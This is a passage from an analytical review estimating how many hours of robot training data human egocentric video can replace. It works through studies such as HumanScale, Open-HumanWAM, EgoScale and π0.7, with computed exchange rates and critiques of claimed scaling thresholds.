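Data from a different robot also has an embodiment gap. Kareer and colleagues collected 400 bussing demonstrations, or 7.45 hours, on a UR5, an industrial arm, and used them to train a policy for the ARX robot. Both the UR5 data and the 3 hours of human video improved on the baseline, but neither matched data from the ARX robot. If the two gains were equal, one hour of human video would be worth about 2.5 hours of UR5 data (computed). Kareer and colleagues claim only that the two follow a similar pattern, and they tested a single task, so 2.5 is a rough guide at best.

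Still, the comparison matters when counting robot hours, because public robot data comes from many different machines and a team with one particular robot can't treat all of it as target-robot data. Human video may compare well with the data from other robots.

Data from other robots may also become more useful as models improve. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al.) introduced a successor to the π0.5 model. The new model folded shirts on a pair of UR5e arms with an 80% success rate, although all its folding data came from other robots, mostly smaller and lighter ones. Ten of the company's most experienced operators succeeded 80.6% of the time when they steered the UR5e arms through the task for the first time. If models can transfer skills between robots this well, the case for using human video instead of data from other robots will be weaker.

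### Is a huge robot dataset necessary?

Other experiments show that human video can help without broad robot pretraining. EgoMimic needed only two hours of robot data, but it relied on careful processing to align the human and robot data. Broad pretraining may align them the way this processing does for a small policy, which would explain why the Physical Intelligence recipe fails on a weakly pretrained model.

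A large amount of human video may also make up for less robot data. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on a fixed set of about 354 hours of robot data (computed), roughly a quarter of it simulated, and increased the human data from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, the error in predicting wrist position fell by 20.2% for a VLA and 18.8% for a WAM. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently.

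The effect on completed tasks was smaller. In a simulated kitchen, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the WAM. With 240 trials per policy, either gain on its own could be due to chance (computed), though both models improved. Yuan and colleagues didn't vary the amount of robot data, so their results don't show how much of it human video can replace. They are evidence against the idea that human video is useless without an enormous amount of robot data. Both studies are consistent with the narrower conclusion that a few hours of unprocessed human video help only if the robot model is already strong.

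### Diversity, quantity and the supposed threshold

Kareer and colleagues attribute the effect to the diversity of the pretraining data. But their design adds scenes and tasks by adding data, so quantity rises too. In its post, the company credits "quantity and diversity" together. To separate the two, an experiment would have to keep the hours of data fixed and change only how many scenes and tasks the data covers.

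Ai and colleagues ran a test of that kind on π0.7, training one version without the fifth of the data that had the most varied tasks and another without a random fifth. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the most varied tasks did much worse on short tasks it had not trained on. So diversity matters for robot learning in general, but the test didn't measure how well either version learned from human video. Ai and colleagues also caution that a very large dataset is hard to divide cleanly by diversity.

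Kareer and colleagues write that transfer emerges once pretraining passes a critical point, but six models are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a steady rise that starts small. With 20 to 40 trials per score, the tests could easily miss a real gain of 10 points at the 25% level.

The scoring can also make a smooth improvement look sudden. The robot succeeds at the spice task only if it places all three bottles. If its chance of placing each bottle rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, and the placements are independent, its success rate on the task rises from about 13% to 34% to 73%. Equal gains per bottle therefore produce growing gains in the score. The bussing and egg tasks give credit for each item, so this can't explain their results.

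If human video becomes useful only above some threshold of robot data, a smaller laboratory would waste money by buying video before reaching it. If the value of video instead rises steadily with robot data, some would be worth buying earlier. The pretraining levels in the test are percentages of a private dataset, so outsiders can't tell where their own data would fall.

The study proposes that the effect arises because broad pretraining leads the model to represent human and robot actions in the same way. It supports this with t-SNE, a method that plots a model's internal representations in two dimensions, keeping similar items close together where possible. In these plots, human and robot examples form separate clusters without robot pretraining and increasingly overlap as pretraining increases.

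The plots fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it. t-SNE can distort the distances between clusters, and two things that improve with pretraining will correlate even if neither causes the other. A stronger test would change how well the representations match while keeping the pretraining data the same. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) comes closer by keeping the human video fixed and changing the training objective. It concludes that diverse data alone isn't enough to produce representations that work for both people and robots, and that learning to predict across different demonstrations helps more.

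### From staged recordings to ordinary video

Kareer and colleagues note that they used only tens of hours of human video, all of it in staged episodes. Demonstrators repeated set tasks, followed a prescribed strategy and kept their hands in view, and reviewers rejected about a tenth of the recordings. For the spice and dresser tasks, the team filmed in the same rooms where it would test the robot. An hour of video of someone's ordinary work in an unrelated kitchen could be worth much less for those tests. The wrist cameras also improved results on bussing and the dresser, so a rate near 1 for the dresser may not hold for video from a head camera alone.

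The study also used human video only in post-training, whereas Ma and colleagues pretrained on it. π0.7 goes further than π0.5 by training two parts of the system on egocentric human video. One is the policy, which also trains on robot data. The other is a separate image model, which generates a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later and passes it to the policy as a goal. Like a WAM's video prediction, the image model doesn't need action labels for training.

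These goal images improved shirt folding on the UR5e arms, and the human video included some appliances like those in π0.7's cooking tests, so human video may have contributed to both results. But Ai and colleagues don't report how many hours of it they used, and they ran no test without it to measure its effect.

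## Pretraining on thousands of hours of human video

Physical Intelligence added a few hours of human video to a model that had already trained on a lot of robot data. Other teams instead pretrain on thousands of hours of video of people working in homes and workplaces, then adapt the model with a small set of robot demonstrations. If this works, human video replaces the large, general robot datasets that are in shortest supply.

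### Ego4D and the need to filter

Researchers first used such video more narrowly, to train only the visual part of a policy, the network that turns camera images into a compact description of the scene. R3M, which Nair and colleagues released in 2022, did this with Ego4D. The policy still learned its movements entirely from robot demonstrations. Amirian and colleagues list R3M among several projects in which human video improved robots' visual representations. It wasn't clear that training the visual part required video of people, though, because Dasari and colleagues found in 2023 that ordinary image collections such as ImageNet were competitive.

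*Ego Guidance* (2026) also uses Ego4D without action labels. For each clip, the model predicts the visual features of the frame about half a second later. Only robot data trains the part of the model that outputs movements, so the video can help only by improving the layers which that part shares with the feature predictor.

The team pretrained on 230 hours of robot data from DROID, with and without Ego4D, then fine-tuned on simulated robot demonstrations. It tested the policies under changes such as new lighting, backgrounds and object layouts. Adding all 3,976 hours of raw Ego4D gave worse results than robot data alone. Keeping only clips with a steady camera left 1,893 hours, which brought at most a small improvement over robot data alone. Requiring a visible hand as well left 975 hours, and the policy pretrained with those beat the robot-only policy late in fine-tuning.

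An hour of unfiltered human video can therefore increase the amount of robot data needed. A likely reason is that human clips made up half of every training batch, so the shared layers were trained much of the time on footage with no hands at work.

Heavy filtering is common. For *EgoStudy*, Yuan and colleagues cut about 18,000 hours of raw video to roughly 1,850. Exchange rates based on filtered video therefore overstate how much robot data a recorded hour can replace. If a filtered hour replaces three robot hours but only a quarter of the footage is kept, a recorded hour replaces about 0.75 robot hours.

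### Equal hours of human and robot pretraining

*HumanScale* comes closest to measuring how much robot data human video can replace in pretraining. Ma and colleagues pretrained the model on amounts ranging from 100 to 5,000 hours of each kind of data, then gave every version the same robot post-training. The robot pretraining data came from existing datasets.

The table gives the validation action loss on tasks covered by post-training ("seen") and on others ("unseen"). Lower is better.

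| Pretraining | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No human or robot data (computed) | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 100 human hours | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 human hours | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 robot hours | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

Between 100 and 5,000 human hours, the loss roughly follows a logarithmic law:

L = a − b ln(D)

Here D is the number of hours of video, and a and b are constants fitted separately for seen and unseen tasks. Each doubling of the hours lowers the loss by the same amount, so the 5,000th hour lowers it a fiftieth as much as the 100th. The first 100 hours account for more than half of the total improvement on both sets of tasks (computed).

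For seen tasks, the law gives an estimate of how much human video matches 5,000 robot hours. The two human results fix the slope:

b = (0.0080 − 0.0067) / ln(5,000 / 100) ≈ 0.00033

The next step is to find the number of human hours at which the loss equals the robot result of 0.0071:

0.0080 − 0.00033 × ln(D / 100) = 0.0071

ln(D / 100) ≈ 2.7

D ≈ 1,500 hours

**Exchange rate** = 5,000 / 1,500 ≈ 3.3 (computed)

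This figure is rough, because rounding in the published losses alone could put it anywhere from about 2.5 to 4.5 (computed), and because the law fits the seen tasks less closely than the unseen ones.

On unseen tasks, pretraining on 100 hours of human video worked better than pretraining on 5,000 hours of robot data. The loss after robot pretraining stayed near 0.025 with either 100 or 5,000 hours, so more robot data of this kind showed no sign of ever matching the video. There is therefore no finite exchange rate between human and robot hours here, and dividing 5,000 by 100 to get a rate of at least 50 would be misleading.

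### What the HumanScale comparison leaves open

*HumanScale* reports in its abstract that, with equal amounts of pretraining data, human video gives a 24% lower loss and success rates 52.5% and 90% higher. But these figures match the paper's comparisons with a model that had only general video training and no robot-related pretraining. On a real two-armed robot, that model succeeded in 40% of trials with familiar objects and none with new ones. The model pretrained on human video succeeded in 92.5% and 90% respectively, so the reported gains in success rate are percentage points.

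Ma and colleagues compared human and robot data by validation action loss, where human video did better by about 20% on unseen tasks and 6% on seen ones (computed). They didn't run the robot-pretrained model on a robot.

The robot data was also narrow, coming largely from fixed workstations and scripted tasks, while the team chose the human video for its variety. A robot dataset recorded in many homes, like Physical Intelligence's, might have kept improving results on unseen tasks. The rate of 3.3 is useful to a laboratory choosing between human video and existing robot data, but it may be too high for robot data collected for variety.

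As in the single-task experiments, humans worked faster than robots, so 100 hours contained about 45,000 human trajectories but only 8,000 robot ones. If those proportions hold at larger scales, each human trajectory replaced about 0.6 of a robot trajectory (computed). As in EgoMimic, human data is worth more than robot data per hour but less per demonstration.

### Does a lower loss make a better robot?

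*EgoScale*, which pretrained a VLA on five amounts of human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, offers some evidence that it does. The error in predicting held-out human hand movements followed the same kind of logarithmic law, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is an exact fit.

The researchers then post-trained each version on robot demonstrations of difficult tasks for a 22-joint hand, such as separating one card from a deck or transferring liquid with a syringe. The average completion score was 0.30 after 1,000 hours of video and rose with every increase in hours. Versions with lower prediction error on human hands also performed better on a real robot, at least across these five versions of one model.

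The best results also depended on data that ordinary video can't supply. Between pretraining and post-training, the team added a mid-training stage that used about 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from the robot, with both performing the same 344 kinds of tabletop task. The cameras had matching viewpoints, and the same gloves and trackers recorded the people and controlled the robot. Human pretraining alone beat mid-training alone on most tasks, but the two together worked best.

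After both stages, the model needed only one robot demonstration to fold a shirt with a success rate of up to 88%, although mid-training had already included other folding tasks. *EgoScale* didn't test a model pretrained on a large robot dataset, so it can't show how much robot data the human video replaces. It suggests that a few hours of carefully matched robot data are still valuable after pretraining on 20,000 hours of video.

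The gains in *EgoStudy* were much smaller, at just under three percentage points of simulated success per tenfold increase in human video (computed). But the robot training data already included the simulated kitchen, so human video had little new to add.

### Success rates at equal hours

*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with HumanScale, later repeated the comparison using task completion as the measure. The team pretrained a world-action model on human or robot data, then post-trained it on 50 simulated robot demonstrations for each of 50 tasks. All the demonstrations had the same plain background and lighting. Some tests changed only the background and table surface, while others also changed the clutter, lighting and table height.

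| Pretraining | Background and table surface changed | All conditions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human hours | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| 5,000 human hours | 52.3% | 27.6% |
| 5,000 robot hours | 45.6% | 22.4% |

In both tests and in the original conditions, 1,000 human hours beat 5,000 robot hours, so the exchange rate is above 5 robot hours per human hour (computed). The 2.6-point lead with a changed background is a little under two standard errors (computed), so the rate there could be exactly 5 or slightly less.

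With 100 hours of each, however, robot data did slightly better in both altered settings, so the rate was below 1. Human video gained its advantage as the datasets grew.

Unlike in *HumanScale*, robot pretraining kept improving results under changed conditions. The difference may come from the tests. The simulator changed the surroundings of tasks the robot had practised, while *HumanScale* tested new tasks. Existing robot data may be reasonably good at teaching a policy to ignore changes in its surroundings, such as a new tablecloth, but much worse at preparing it for new tasks.

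In familiar conditions, the benefit depended on the model. A stronger version, which generates a short video of the future before choosing its movements, succeeded in 87.9% of familiar trials without any human video. With 100 to 50,000 hours of it, the model scored between 87.4% and 89.0%, so human video replaced almost no robot data in that test. When the background and table surface were changed, 50,000 hours raised success from 29.2% to 73.2%.

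### How many robot demonstrations are still needed

Ma, Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations in post-training. When the background changed, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video and post-trained on 5 demonstrations per task beat a model post-trained on 50 without human pretraining.

Human video replaced fewer robot demonstrations in familiar conditions. With 10 demonstrations per task, adding the 5,000 hours of video raised success from 34.5% to 50.1%, still below the 69.5% achieved with 50 demonstrations and no human video.

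The tenfold saving in demonstrations took 5,000 hours of video. Going from 50 demonstrations to 5 on each of 50 tasks saves 2,250 demonstrations. If each took a minute to record, that would save 37.5 robot hours, or only 0.0075 robot hours per hour of video (computed). A laboratory would be unlikely to record that much video just to avoid a week of teleoperation. Pretraining makes sense because a model needs it only once, and many laboratories can then adapt the model to many tasks.

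Pretraining on 50,000 hours of human video raised a real robot's average success rate across four tasks from 57.5% to 87.5% in familiar conditions, with 50 robot demonstrations per task. With a different tablecloth or lighting, the rate rose from 2.5% to 67.5%. The comparison model had no robot pretraining, so these gains don't show how much robot data the video replaced.

### Adding video to a large robot dataset

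An hour of human video seems to replace much less robot data for a team that already has thousands of robot hours and wants a model to work without post-training. In another *Open-HumanWAM* experiment, a larger model received a picture of the desired result and attempted simulated tasks on a robot absent from its training data. Increasing the robot data from 2,005 to 14,618 hours raised average success from 2.80% to 11.48%. Adding 45,938 hours of human video to the larger robot dataset raised average success to 13.94%.

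To match that last gain of 2.46 points with robot data alone, the team would need to go beyond 14,618 hours, so the robot-only curve has to be extended:

| Assumed shape of the robot-only curve | Extra robot hours needed (computed) | Exchange rate (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | about 3,600 | 0.08 |
| Logarithmic | about 11,000 | 0.24 |

The true rate would be higher if the robot-only curve flattened sooner. The first 15,901 human hours produced about two-thirds of the gain, so their rate was higher, at roughly 0.15 to 0.43 (computed).

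Post-training the same models on 50 demonstrations per task changes the rate at which human video replaces robot data, even though the pretraining video and robot data are the same as before. In the test with all conditions varied, more robot-only pretraining had stopped helping, with 70.96% success after 8,475 hours and 70.80% after 14,618. Adding the full set of human video raised success to 74.36%, so the rate in that test has no finite value.

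The video also helped on a physical robot without post-training, raising average success across 20 tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%. Human clips made up about 76% of the training samples. Giving human and robot data equal weight instead raised success on the ten harder tasks from 19% to 27% but lowered it on the ten easier ones from 42% to 31%. Many of the harder tasks required precise placement or two hands, and robot data may be more useful for those skills.

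### Labels, variety and the largest models

Action labels can make the same hours of video more useful for pretraining. Ma, Li and colleagues pretrained two models on 1,000 hours of footage. One learned only to predict future video, while the other also learned from action labels on about half of the footage. With a changed background, the video-only model succeeded 13.0% of the time and the one trained with labels 34.8%. In a separate test, converting the labels from different datasets to the same coordinate system raised success from 43.2% to 52.2%.

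The evidence on variety is less consistent. In *Open-HumanWAM*, results improved faster when the number of tasks and scenes grew along with the hours, partly because the small datasets in that series covered few tasks and gave weaker results to begin with. A calculation from the fitted curves puts the success rate in tests with a changed background about 8 points higher for 100 hours spread over 2,288 tasks than for 100 hours covering 62 tasks. But *Ego Guidance* found no consistent gain from increasing the variety of scenes, objects or interactions while holding the number of clips fixed.

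Companies have gone well beyond 50,000 hours. Dyna Robotics says it pretrained its DYNA-2 world-action model on over a million hours of egocentric video, without relying on scarce action data. It calls the result the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". The company says adapting the model to a new task still takes hours of local fine-tuning.

NVIDIA (2026) had already claimed a "first-ever dexterity scaling law" in April for GR00T N1.7, a VLA trained on more than 20,000 hours of human video. It announced the model's successor, GR00T 2, in November (Docca, 2026). Neither company's law shows how much robot data human video can replace without a robot-only curve for comparison, and *HumanScale* and *Open-HumanWAM* measured that curve only up to 5,000 and 14,618 hours, respectively.
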